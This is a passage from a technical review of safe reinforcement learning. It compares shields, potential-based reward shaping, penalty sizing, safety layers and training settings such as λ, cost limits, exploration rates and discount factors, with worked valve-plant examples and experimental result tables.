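| Method | Rule 1: return | Rule 1: violations | Rule 2: return | Rule 2: violations |
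|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 alone | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| Earlier approximate shield | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 506 | 25.6 | 80 | 16.8 |
| CPO | 543 | 23.9 | 342 | 22.0 |

RECREG had the highest average return under both rules, but its advantage over the earlier shield is not conclusive because results varied widely between runs. It also had slightly more violations than that shield. Under the first rule, even DreamerV3 alone had few violations, since the rule closely matches good play. The results under the second rule are clearer evidence that shielding helps, because RECREG reduced violations by 86% without lowering the return.

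Reducing violations lowered reward more in three Safety Gym tasks, in which the robots relied on camera images. RECREG reduced violations by 89% to 96% compared with DreamerV3 alone, but its return was 22% lower in the easiest task and about 60% lower in the other two. The robots still committed about 4 to 21 violations per 1,000 steps.

### When shielding speeds up learning and when it slows it down

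A shield can speed up learning by preventing failures that teach the agent little about its task. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's grid worlds, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. An agent with a shield quickly learned to do so, while an agent without one was caught throughout training. In Snake, the agent with an online shield had no collisions and earned high rewards from the start. It won 96 of 100 test games with its shield on, while the agent trained without one won 54.

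ProbShield usually made PPO learn slightly more slowly, and much more slowly in the bridge tasks. This was partly because the shielded agent had a harder problem to solve. Without a shield, PPO could quickly learn the shortest route to the goal, which was too dangerous, whereas the shielded agent had to find a longer, safe route.

Too much caution can also make an agent perform worse. In one Snake experiment, agents trained with a very strict shield received slightly less reward than those trained with a looser one. The strict shield stopped them from collecting apples whenever there was a small risk of collision, which gave the other snake time to win.

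The choice of replacement action matters too. Suppose 12 valves are open, the limit is 12, and the agent's goal is to have valve 15 open instead of valve 3. If it proposes opening valve 15 without first closing valve 3, the shield replaces that action with doing nothing. The state doesn't change, so an agent that always picks its highest-valued action will make the same proposal indefinitely.

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) simulate the agent and the shield together. If the agent's plan is unsafe within the next few steps, their method updates a temporary copy of the nearby Q-values to account for the actions the shield would substitute. The agent then uses these values to choose an action, and the shield checks it before the agent acts. In grid worlds, even short simulations could be enough to find the best safe path. The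 guarantee of no violations relies on a correct safety model and a fallback controller that the engineer supplies, and the agent must start in a state that this controller can keep safe.

An agent trained with a shield may depend on it afterwards, as an agent trained with a mask may. Könighofer and colleagues trained neural-network agents to play Snake, then tested each in 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. Some agents trained with an "informed" shield, which penalized them by 100 for each blocked action in the states they visited.

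| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, strict | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, loose | 741 | 925 |

Agents trained with a shield performed well with it but won far fewer games once it was removed. Penalties for blocked actions helped, but not enough to match agents trained without a shield. One proposed explanation is that these penalties are harder to learn from because they follow actions that might cause a collision several steps later, rather than the collision itself.

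## How does reward shaping change learning speed and safety?

Reward shaping changes the reward the agent learns from, so unlike a shield, it doesn't have to check the agent's actions while the agent runs. An engineer can use shaping to guide the agent towards its original goal, or add a penalty that changes the goal. Guidance can speed up learning, and one form of it provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent may still cause accidents while it learns. A penalty of the right size can make the finished policy safer, but if the agent misjudges the risks, there may be no size that works.

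In this section, a violation is an unsafe event, such as a burst pipe, and d is the cost limit.

### Guiding the agent without changing its goal

Suppose an engineer wants the valve plant to reach full production sooner and adds a reward of 1 whenever the agent opens a valve. The agent can then open and close valve 7 for a whole episode, collecting 50 bonuses in 100 steps while delivering little product. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a well-known case from 1998 in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received extra reward for progress and learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly.

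Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a solution in 1999. In potential-based shaping, the engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential is the number of open valves and γ = 0.99, opening a sixth valve changes the reward by 0.99 × 6 − 5 = 0.94. Closing it again changes the reward by 0.99 × 5 − 6 = −1.05, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly opening and closing the valve.

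The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. The discounted sum of the added terms is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. After T steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the engineer can set the potential of every end state to zero. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s_0). The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

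Potential-based shaping with a potential function Φ changes the Q-function from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the ranking of actions within each state stays the same. Shaping can still speed up learning because it gives the agent immediate feedback. In the ideal case, Φ(s) equals the expected future reward of the best policy from s. The shaped reward for a single step then equals, on average, the advantage of the action the agent just took, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead.

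A good potential also makes a neural critic easier to train, because the critic only has to learn the difference between the true value and the potential. A poor potential can make that difference harder to learn than the true value itself. For example, if Φ drops by 100 as soon as a 13th valve opens, the critic has to reproduce that jump, which a linear model of the valve settings can't do.

### Shaping in a constrained problem

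Shaping the reward in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) doesn't change which safe policy is best. It shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount and leaves its expected cost unchanged, so the same policies meet the cost limit and the same one among them has the highest expected reward.

An engineer can also shape the cost, for example to warn the agent before the pressure reaches its limit. With a cost potential Φ_C, each policy's expected cost becomes

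J_C′(π) = J_C(π) − E[Φ_C(s_0)].

The limit has to move by the same amount, from d to d − E[Φ_C(s_0)]. In the earlier example, the expected cost was 40 for bold operation and 10 for cautious operation, and the limit was 25. If the starting state has a cost potential of 20, the shaped costs are 20 and −10, and the correct limit is 5. If the limit stayed at 25, the agent would be allowed to run the plant boldly all the time.

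The terms cancel only if the total uses the same discount factor as the shaping term. Suppose the shaping uses γ = 0.99, but the limit applies to the undiscounted cost of a 100-step episode. If the final state has a potential of 0 and every earlier state has a potential of 10, the shaped total is 19.9 below the true cost. With matching discount factors, it would be 10 below. When potentials differ between states, the gap also depends on which states the policy visits, so no single correction to the limit works for every policy.

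A simple way to avoid this problem is to use the shaped cost only to train the policy and the cost critic, and to compare the measured, unshaped cost with the original limit. A shield that uses the critic's predictions must add Φ_C(s) back to them before comparing them with its threshold.

### What breaks the guarantee

**Non-zero potentials at the end of an episode** can reward accidents. Suppose the potential is again the number of open valves. An agent starts with 8 valves open and opens one more at each step, until the pipe bursts on the fifth step with 13 open. If the engineer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the agent keeps a bonus of 0.99^5 × 13 = 12.4. An agent that finishes a 100-step episode safely with 12 valves open keeps only 0.99^100 × 12 = 4.4, which is 8 units of reward less than the agent that burst the pipe.

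**Potentials that change during training** may no longer cancel. For example, the agent might gain 5 for arriving in a state and lose 8 for leaving it because the engineer updated Φ in between. Bahrpeyma notes that researchers have extended the guarantee to potentials that vary over time. The terms still cancel if the agent loses the same amount when it leaves a state as it gained when it arrived.

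Replayed data can mix old and new potentials. Suppose the agent recorded one action in a state when its potential was 2 and another when it was 5, and the records are otherwise identical. The first action then looks better by 3, although both are equally good. The engineer can avoid this by storing unshaped rewards and recalculating the shaping term each time the agent reuses a step. Even then, the critic's estimates still partly reflect the old potential, and bootstrapping carries them into its new targets.

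Modern systems often combine all these complications with a neural network. Bahrpeyma reviews twelve families of methods that adapt rewards or other guidance during training, and finds little theory that directly addresses how shaping terms that change during training interact with function approximation, bootstrapping and replay. It is also unresolved how quickly the shaping can change without making learning unstable. The review selects representative work and does not search the literature systematically, so it may have missed relevant results.

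A shaping potential can change in value during an episode and still count as fixed rather than adaptive, if the rule for calculating it stays the same. For example, a potential may depend on how many consecutive steps the pressure has been high. Bahrpeyma classes this as a fixed potential over a larger state, so the original guarantee can still apply. The guarantee does not cover replacing the original reward with a learned one, because the shaping theorem applies only to terms added to the original reward.

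### The best policy may stay the same while training becomes more dangerous

Potential-based shaping doesn't change how policies rank, so the best safe policy stays the same, but it can affect how many accidents happen while the agent learns that ranking. Suppose the potential is 5 times the number of open valves, and an over-pressure step incurs a cost but doesn't end the episode. Opening a 13th valve then brings an immediate shaping reward of 0.99 × 65 − 60 = 4.35, which gives an agent whose cost critic hasn't yet learned about the danger a strong reason to open it. A potential that falls as the pressure nears the limit would discourage the agent from opening it and could prevent many early accidents.

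Goodall and Belardinelli tested two ways of shaping the cost in *RECREG*. They used the 15 × 15 grid described earlier, with a rule that an agent entering a certain kind of square must stay there for one more step. A finite automaton tracks whether the agent is obeying the rule. Both methods use the potential-based formula, but they give the automaton's states different potentials:

- Automated shaping gives higher potentials to states closer to a violation, so moving towards a violation increases the cost.
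- Cycle-based shaping uses the number of transitions needed to return to the automaton's initial state, so the agent has an incentive to return there quickly.

In the valve plant, the pipe bursts after four high-pressure steps in a row. Suppose automated shaping assigns a potential of 1 after three such steps and multiplies it by 0.9 for each step further from the burst. The potentials after zero and one high-pressure steps are 0.73 and 0.81, so with γ = 0.99, the first high-pressure step adds a cost of only 0.07. Under cycle-based shaping, these potentials are 0 and 1, so the same step adds 0.99. Cycle-based shaping subtracts all of that added cost when the pressure returns to normal.

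In the experiment, automated shaping made RECREG's model-free mode slightly unstable and led it to a suboptimal policy. Cycle-based shaping made learning more stable and led to the best policy. The contrast was stronger for Q-learning with a fixed penalty for violations. In the paper's main experiments, this method averaged a return of 22.7 on the same task and was safe in 94.9% of episodes. Automated shaping made it collapse to a very safe policy that earned no reward, while cycle-based shaping improved both safety and reward.

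Goodall and Belardinelli see the collapse as evidence that methods with a fixed penalty are sensitive to small changes in cost. The result may also reflect conditions that the invariance proof doesn't cover. The cycle-based method gives violations an infinite potential, which a program presumably has to replace with a large number, and this may act as an extra penalty. RECREG's backup policy also doesn't discount costs before a violation, so the shaping terms don't cancel exactly if the shaping formula's discount factor is below 1. The paper reports shaping results only as learning curves for one task and doesn't test these explanations.

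### How good shaping can reduce exploration

The invariance proof shows that potential-based shaping leaves the goal unchanged, but not that it speeds up learning. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves that a good guess at future rewards can reduce the number of states an agent needs to explore. Its method uses the guess to direct exploration and doesn't add a potential term to the reward.

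The agent starts with a guess G(s) at the future reward of the best policy from each state. The guess may be too low, but by no more than a factor of β, so the true value must never exceed βG(s). The method builds on UCBVI, a tabular algorithm that adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried. Gupta and colleagues scale each bonus according to the guess, so that the bonus is no larger than necessary, and cap the estimated value of each state at βG(s).

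The cap lets the agent abandon whole regions. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a maze, with the goal somewhere to the left, and the best policy from the start is worth 50. The guessed value of the first square on the right is 30, and β = 1.5. Moving right brings no immediate reward, so once the agent has learned where that move leads, it can't value the move at more than 1.5 × 30 = 45. Its estimate for moving left is optimistic and stays at or above 50 with high probability. The agent therefore stops going right and never needs to explore the rest of the right half.

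The number of times it tries the bad move is at most about

(β G_max / Δ)²,

leaving out constants and logarithms. G_max is the largest guess and Δ is the gap between the two values. With G_max = 50 and Δ = 5, this is 225 tries. If β were 1.7, the cap would be 51, above the value of moving left, and the guess could not rule out the right half at all.

For the remaining states, the main part of the regret bound is

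H β G_max √(S_left A T),

again leaving out logarithms. S_left is the number of states the guess can't rule out, A is the number of actions and T is the number of episodes. Halving S_left halves the number of episodes needed to bring this part of the average loss down to a given level.

The second part of the bound depends on how many moves lead into the abandoned region. A maze may have only one doorway into it, but in the valve plant, if valve 20 is never worth opening, half of the settings are unnecessary and the agent can enter that half from any of 524,288 settings. An agent using a table has to learn not to open valve 20 separately for each setting it visits. A function approximator could generalize across settings, but the proof doesn't cover function approximation.

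The proof doesn't cover safety either. The agent abandons an action because it leads to little reward, but it may try the action hundreds of times first, and each try is an accident if the action is dangerous.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method in simulated mazes with β = 1.5 and 1.9. Using both the cap and the scaled bonuses generally worked best, and the cap usually helped more than the bonuses. The gain was large in a maze with a long corridor leading away from the goal, and smaller in a maze with only one corridor. The researchers made each guess by randomly rescaling the true values, so the agent started with much better information than an engineer would usually have. They also note that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and more often hand-design extra rewards, which may change the goal.

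### Penalties that change the goal

A penalty for harm is meant to change which policy is best, but it can also change how quickly the agent learns. Even a penalty for side effects may help guide learning. The size of a penalty is hard to choose. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) note in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* that low collision penalties can make an agent reckless, while high ones can discourage it from exploring.

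Suppose an agent has three options. A safe route pays 30 and has a 1% risk of harm, a shortcut pays 40 and has a 3% risk, and standing still pays 0 and has no risk. With a penalty p for harm, their expected values are

safe route: 30 − 0.01p

shortcut: 40 − 0.03p

standing still: 0.

The safe route is the best of the three options when the penalty p is between 500 and 3,000. Below 500 the shortcut beats it, and above 3,000 standing still does.

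Suppose the critic underestimates the shortcut's risk as 1.3%. The safe route then beats the shortcut only when the penalty p is above 3,333, but at penalties that high, standing still is better than both. So no penalty makes the agent choose the safe route, as the table shows.

| Penalty | Safe route | Shortcut, true risk | Shortcut, estimated risk | Choice with true risk | Choice with estimated risk |
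|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 26 | 28 | 34.8 | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 27 | Safe route | Shortcut |
| 2,900 | 1 | −47 | 2.3 | Safe route | Shortcut |
| 3,500 | −5 | −65 | −5.5 | Standing still | Standing still |

A penalty on risk can rule out the shortcut and keep the safe route only if the safe route appears to have more reward per unit of risk. The safe route's ratio is 30 / 0.01 = 3,000. The shortcut's is 40 / 0.03 ≈ 1,333, but with the mistaken risk estimate it appears to be 40 / 0.013 ≈ 3,077. Any penalty large enough to rule out the shortcut then also rules out the safe route.

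The adaptive λ described earlier, which acts as a penalty that changes during training, has the same problem. A 1% limit on the estimated risk would not solve it either. Under the critic's estimates, the best policy within that limit takes the shortcut 77% of the time and stands still otherwise, for an expected reward of 30.8, but its true risk is 2.3%.

Even with a suitable penalty, the agent needs a lot of experience to estimate these values by trial and error. With p = 2,000, the safe route is worth 10 and the shortcut −20, but the result of each trip depends mostly on whether harm occurs. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 10 takes about 1,560 trips on each route, with about 62 harmful events in total.

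### How large a penalty has to be

If rewards are bounded and the agent can avoid harm completely, a simple calculation gives a penalty that is large enough. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use such a bound from earlier work. They assume that once harm becomes unavoidable, it happens within h steps, and that the agent then receives −P on every later step. The worst case to guard against is an agent that earns the maximum reward for h steps before the harm. Even the least profitable safe policy beats this if

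P > (r_max − r_min) / γ^h − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 12 and γ = 0.99, P must be above 1.3 if harm follows within 10 steps, and above 20.8 if it can take 100. The bound doesn't apply to the three-route example, because both routes carry some risk.

Honari and colleagues also reduce rewards according to risk, multiplying each positive reward by 1 − wρ, where ρ is a critic's estimate of the risk and w is a weight. In the example above, this can work better than a fixed penalty if we treat each route as a single step. With w = 50, the safe route is worth 30 × 0.5 = 15, and the shortcut, even with its risk underestimated at 1.3%, is worth 40 × 0.35 = 14. Standing still is worth 0, so the agent takes the safe route.

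However, the method also changes the goal by multiplying negative rewards by wρ, so they vanish when the estimated risk is zero. An agent that loses 1 per step for wasting time would then have no reason to hurry while that estimate is zero. In seven simulated robotics tasks, the full method had considerably fewer violations than six other methods, with higher or competitive returns.

*ROSARL* handles cases where some risk is unavoidable. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that makes the agent minimise its probability of harm, whatever rewards the task offers. They consider tasks in which an episode ends when the agent reaches either a safe goal or an unsafe state. Their formula is

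penalty = (R_max − R_min) × D / C,

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a step, and the penalty must be at least large enough to make harm no better than the worst ordinary reward.

D is the diameter, the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish an episode. It matters because a long safe route may earn less total reward than a short unsafe one. C is the controllability, which measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, Nangue Tasse and colleagues find the state where the two policies' chances of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. If one policy is only slightly safer than another, the penalty must be large for that difference to outweigh a difference in reward.

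In the three-route example, each route counts as one step, so D = 1. The two moving routes differ in risk by 2 percentage points, so C = 0.02. The formula gives (40 − 30) × 1 / 0.02 = 500, the lower limit found above. With the critic's mistaken estimate, C is 0.003 and the penalty is 3,333. That penalty would work under the analysis in *ROSARL*, which includes only policies that eventually finish and so excludes standing still. In the valve plant, an agent can often avoid a penalty by keeping every valve closed, so the upper limit still matters.

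Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any penalty above the value given by their formula makes the best policy as safe as possible. They also state that any smaller penalty makes it unsafe, but this can't be true for every task, because no penalty is needed when the safest route already earns the most reward.

The paper's own example also shows this. An agent can head for a goal two steps away or an unsafe state one step away, and each ordinary step gives a reward of −1. When actions always work, the formula gives a penalty of 2, which is correct because the safe route has a total reward of −2. When actions fail with probability 0.4, C falls to 0.2 and the formula gives a penalty of 10, although any penalty above 2.7 is enough.

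The formula is especially hard to use in large problems. Two policies for the valve plant might differ only in a setting that hardly affects safety, so C could be close to zero and the penalty very large. Calculating C and D exactly would also require comparing all possible policies. The practical algorithm therefore sets C to 1 and the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values its critic has predicted so far. If those values are 60 and −20, the penalty is 80. The penalty can grow during training but never shrink, so one mistaken prediction of 500 would keep it at 520 or more for the rest of training.

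In a small grid with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while a learned penalty gave a good balance between safety and learning speed. When they made the agent's movements less reliable, the learned penalty increased.

They also tested the method with neural networks in a modified Safety Gym task, in which a robot moved towards goals and any collision ended the episode. Over ten runs, TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often than ordinary TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, but it also earned less reward. The researchers set the cost limit for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO to zero, the best setting they found. A zero limit causes problems for both kinds of method, as described earlier, so the result doesn't show that a penalty is generally better than a constraint.

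### Penalising danger or correcting the action

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) was an early comparison of penalties with a safety layer, which changes each unsafe action to the nearest one it predicts to be safe. Dalal and colleagues argue that an agent learning from penalties has to violate a constraint often enough for the bad results to affect its value estimates.

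The researchers used four simulated tasks. In two, the agent had to move a ball towards a changing target without leaving a bounded region. In the other two, it had to steer a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. Leaving the region or touching a wall ended the episode. The shaped agent received a penalty whenever it came too close to a boundary. The researchers tried starting the penalty at six different distances and ran each setting ten times.

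With every version of the penalty, a significant share of episodes still ended in violations. The best distance varied between tasks without a clear pattern. Penalties improved performance in the ball tasks, but in the spaceship tasks they made it worse than no shaping, and returns became highly negative. The penalty in the spaceship tasks was 1,000, as large as the reward for reaching the target, so entering the penalised area could cancel out that reward.

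The agent with the safety layer had no violations in any of the ten runs on any task. It also learned faster, because the episodes no longer ended early at a boundary. In the spaceship tasks, it was the only agent that learned to reach the target reliably.

The safety layer had an advantage over the shaped agent because it used data collected before training. For each task, the researchers ran 1,000 episodes of random actions and used the data to train a small network to predict how actions affect the distance to each boundary. Those episodes could also end in violations, which the count of zero doesn't include. The researchers varied only where the penalty began, not its size, and they didn't test potential-based shaping.

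## Which other training settings trade learning speed against safety?

After defining the reward and the cost, an engineer still has to choose many other settings, such as the cost limit, the exploration rate and the learning rates. Some of these trade learning speed against safety, because an agent that experiments freely learns faster but causes more accidents. Others can greatly improve the agent's reward with almost no effect on its final cost.

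In this section, a violation is an excess of total cost over the limit, in one episode or on average.

### λ and the cost limit

Spoor and colleagues measured how λ affects reward and cost on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium. They trained PPO-Lagrangian with λ fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10. They also chose two cost limits per task and compared the best fixed λ with gradient and PID updates at each limit. They ran each setting ten times, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

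The runs with fixed λ give a return-cost frontier for each task, a curve showing the highest return the agent reached at each level of cost. Where the curve is steep, a stricter cost limit reduces return a lot. In a task where a robot moves in a circle, the frontier was steep up to a cost of about 20 and much flatter beyond that. In a button-pressing task, the slope was roughly constant.

For a hopping robot, the frontier was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again. A true frontier can't become steeper as cost rises, because choosing at random between two policies can give any point on the straight line between them. Training therefore probably didn't find the best policies in the middle of the range, unless averaging over runs distorted the curve.

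The best λ varied with the task and the limit, and neither update rule was best in every case. The table shows two of the navigation tasks. In PointGoal1, the robot moves to goals among hazards, and in PointPush1, it pushes a block to a goal.

| Task | Cost limit | Gradient: return | Gradient: cost | PID: return | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.3 | 27.5 |
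| PointGoal1 | 25 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |
| PointPush1 | 10 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| PointPush1 | 25 | 4.4 | 25.4 | 5.5 | 20.4 |

On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 10, PID's return was more than three times that of gradient ascent, but its cost was nearly three times the limit. Gradient ascent met this limit on all four navigation tasks, and PID met it on only one. With a limit of 25, PID met the limit on three tasks and gradient ascent on one, although gradient ascent never exceeded it by more than 2. A comparison at a single limit could therefore favour either rule.

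Some runs can also exceed the limit even when the average is within it. In the circle task with a limit of 25, gradient ascent had an average cost of 19.9, with a standard deviation of 7.7 between runs. If the results are normally distributed, about one trained agent in four would exceed the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

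How much reward is lost under a stricter safety limit depends on the shape of the trade-off between reward and safety. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots with limits of 15, 25 and 35. The agents adapted to each limit, but lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

### How large λ may become

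Many programs cap λ so that it can't grow without bound. If the cap is too low, the penalty is too weak to make the agent safe. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares caps of 2, 5 and 10 for agents trained from fixed records. A simulated drone's cost was 13.3 times the limit with a cap of 2, 0.23 times the limit with a cap of 5, and zero with a cap of 10. In tasks where the cost was already low, a high cap could reduce reward.

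The right cap differs between environments. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that adapts to a new task by using its history of actions and results as input, while its weights stay fixed after training. The network also predicts each action's immediate cost ĉ. The agent multiplies each action's probability by e^(−λĉ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 1 and 0, the probability of the action with cost 1 falls from 50% to 27% with λ = 1, and to 0.005% with λ = 10.

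Kwon and colleagues tested fixed values of λ from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest that kept return above 75% of its level at λ = 0. It was 1 in a grid world with a hidden goal, 10 in a car navigation task and a running task, and 30 in another navigation task and a task with a four-legged robot. They scaled the costs in each environment by their standard deviation, so different units don't explain this range. These values are for adjusting a trained policy's actions and may not suit training.

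### Exploration rate

Suppose an agent acts at random on 5% of steps, and a tenth of its random actions are unsafe. In 1,000 steps it takes about 50 random actions, about five of them unsafe. Lowering the share of random steps to 1% reduces the number of unsafe random actions to about one.

The lower exploration rate also slows learning. With 21 actions, an agent exploring at 5% randomly tries a particular action once every 420 visits to a state, on average. At 1%, this takes 2,100 visits. In both cases the agent takes 21 random actions along the way, about two of them unsafe, so the lower rate only spreads the same number of unsafe actions over a longer time.

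An engineer can avoid some accidents by lowering the exploration rate once the agent has learned enough, as with the SafeDQN agent in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026). Masks and shields can make random actions less likely to be unsafe.

The share of random actions that are unsafe depends on the action set. In the small valve plant with five valves open, a random action opens at most one more, which is safe if the limit is 12. In the large version, about 13% of random settings exceed the limit, so an exploration rate of 5% causes six or seven over-pressure steps in every 1,000.

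Random actions don't always cause many violations. In Kwon and colleagues' grid world, making 30% of an expert's moves random roughly halved its return but raised the share of episodes over their cost limit only from 5.0% to 5.3%.

PPO usually has no separate exploration rate, because its policy already chooses actions at random. Engineers instead set an entropy coefficient, which controls how much the agent is rewarded for keeping its choices random. Too little randomness can harm both reward and safety. In a task from *CRAX* where a robot arm reaches for a target, PPO-Lagrangian with no entropy bonus had a reward of 11.8 and a cost of 32.0, above the limit of 25. With a coefficient of 0.02, it had a reward of 117.3 and a cost of 24.3.

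### Discounting future harm

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a harm 500 steps away counts for only 0.7% of its size, because 0.99^500 ≈ 0.007. If a burst pipe has a cost of 1,000, the cost critic predicts about 7 when the burst is 500 steps away. With a cost weight of λ = 1, an action that gains 8 units of product now and bursts the pipe 500 steps later looks worthwhile. With γ = 0.999, the predicted cost would be 606.

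A limit on discounted cost can also be too high to have any effect. If the cost is at most 1 per step and γ = 0.95, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so a limit of 25 would allow the agent to be unsafe at every step.

Tomilin and colleagues found that the budget discount had a large effect on PPOSauté, a method that tracks how much of the cost limit remains. In their version of the goal task, a discount of 0.95 gave a reward of 36.9 and a cost of 99.8, far above the limit of 25. A discount of 0.999 reduced the cost to 0.2, but the reward fell to −0.6. At 0.99 the cost was still 93.6, so the intermediate value wasn't a good compromise.

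A larger discount factor γ can slow learning because the critic has to predict events further ahead, which are usually less certain. Cost can be discounted less than reward. For example, *PIGDreamer* (2025) lists a baseline that uses 0.995 for cost and 0.99 for reward, so a harm 500 steps away counts for 8% of its size. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 0.9999 for both in a maze task, so the same harm would count for 95%. Neither paper reports a test of how the discount factor affects safety.

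### Eventual discounting

Eventual discounting removes the effect of delay by discounting only when a relevant event happens. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) develops it for tasks where an agent has to keep returning to a set of good states forever. Each visit earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of γ for every earlier visit, regardless of how many steps pass between visits.

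In a version of the paper's example, action A always leads to a loop that visits a good state every two steps. Action B leads to a good state that the agent can visit at every step, but has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. With ordinary discounting and γ = 0.99, the values from the first visit onwards are

A: 1 / (1 − 0.99²) = 50.3

B: 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90.

The agent chooses B because it is visited more often, although it fails 10% of the time. Eventual discounting does not discount the steps between visits, so A is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 and B is still worth 90. The agent therefore chooses A, which always succeeds.

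Goodall and Belardinelli train RECREG's backup policy with eventual discounting, so early and late violations count equally. This suits a single disaster, such as a burst pipe, but not harm that accumulates, such as valve wear.

Removing discounting (γ = 1) may also require a more accurate critic, because bootstrapping errors from distant steps no longer fade. An error of 0.001 per step in the predicted probability of a violation can add up to 0.5 over 500 steps, compared with at most about 0.1 with γ = 0.99.

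### Learning rates for the policy, the critics and λ

In theory, λ should change more slowly than the policy and the critics. Suppose the right λ is 1, the cost is 20 above the limit, and the policy takes ten rounds to respond to a change in λ. With a learning rate of 0.05 for λ, λ rises by 1 each round and reaches 10 before the policy responds, so the agent becomes far too cautious. With a rate of 0.005, λ reaches 1 in those ten rounds. But if the right λ were 10, the slower rate would take 100 rounds to reach it, and the agent would exceed its limit for much longer than with the faster rate.

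Tomilin and colleagues tested this trade-off on three tasks. Raising PPO-Lagrangian's λ learning rate from 3 to 30 reduced reward by about a quarter in both the pushing and reaching tasks. It also raised cost from 24.0 to 28.3 in the reaching task. With PID updates, raising the proportional gain from 1 to either 10 or 30 lowered cost from 28.3 to 25.1 in the goal task, but raising it from 1 to 30 halved the reward in the reaching task.

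A slow response may also explain PID's poor result at the limit of 10 in Spoor and colleagues' experiments. They used a single set of gains, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. With these gains, an excess cost of 17.5 adds only 0.00175 per round to the integral part of λ, or about 3 over the 1,750 rounds of training. The gradient rule as the paper gives it, with a learning rate of 0.035, adds 0.61 to λ in a single round for the same excess.

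Comparing the learning rates for λ and the network directly can be misleading. SafeDQN uses 0.001 for λ and 0.00025 for the network, but the size of each step also depends on the excess cost for λ and on the optimizer for the network. It is more useful to measure how many updates the policy needs to respond to a change in λ.

Another option is to correct the policy before λ has adjusted. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a temporary correction whenever the cost exceeds its limit. The correction is weaker where a small change to the policy has a large effect on cost, which helps avoid overshooting. In navigation and locomotion tests, agents returned to the limit faster and kept high reward.

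### Settings that change reward more than final cost

Other settings had little effect on final cost in *CRAX*. The table shows PPO-Lagrangian's results on the pushing task, where the cost limit was 25. The standard settings gave a reward of 25.3 and a cost of 24.6, and each row shows the result of changing one of them.

| Setting | Standard value | New value | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
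| Learning rate of policy and critics | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 10.1 | 24.7 |
| Learning rate of policy and critics | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 51.4 | 25.1 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.005 | 0 | 4.7 | 24.6 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.005 | 0.02 | 70.1 | 25.0 |
| PPO clip range | 0.3 | 0.1 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.95 | 33.8 | 25.1 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.995 | 14.7 | 25.1 |

The largest gain came from narrowing PPO's clip range, which limits how much each round can change the policy, so smaller policy changes don't always slow learning. The experiments changed the learning rates of the policy and the critics together, so they don't show the best ratio between the two.

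Each result averages only three runs. Tomilin and colleagues found that three runs gave a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 40% on average. The difference between rewards of 25 and 81 is probably real, but the effect of the discount factor is less certain.

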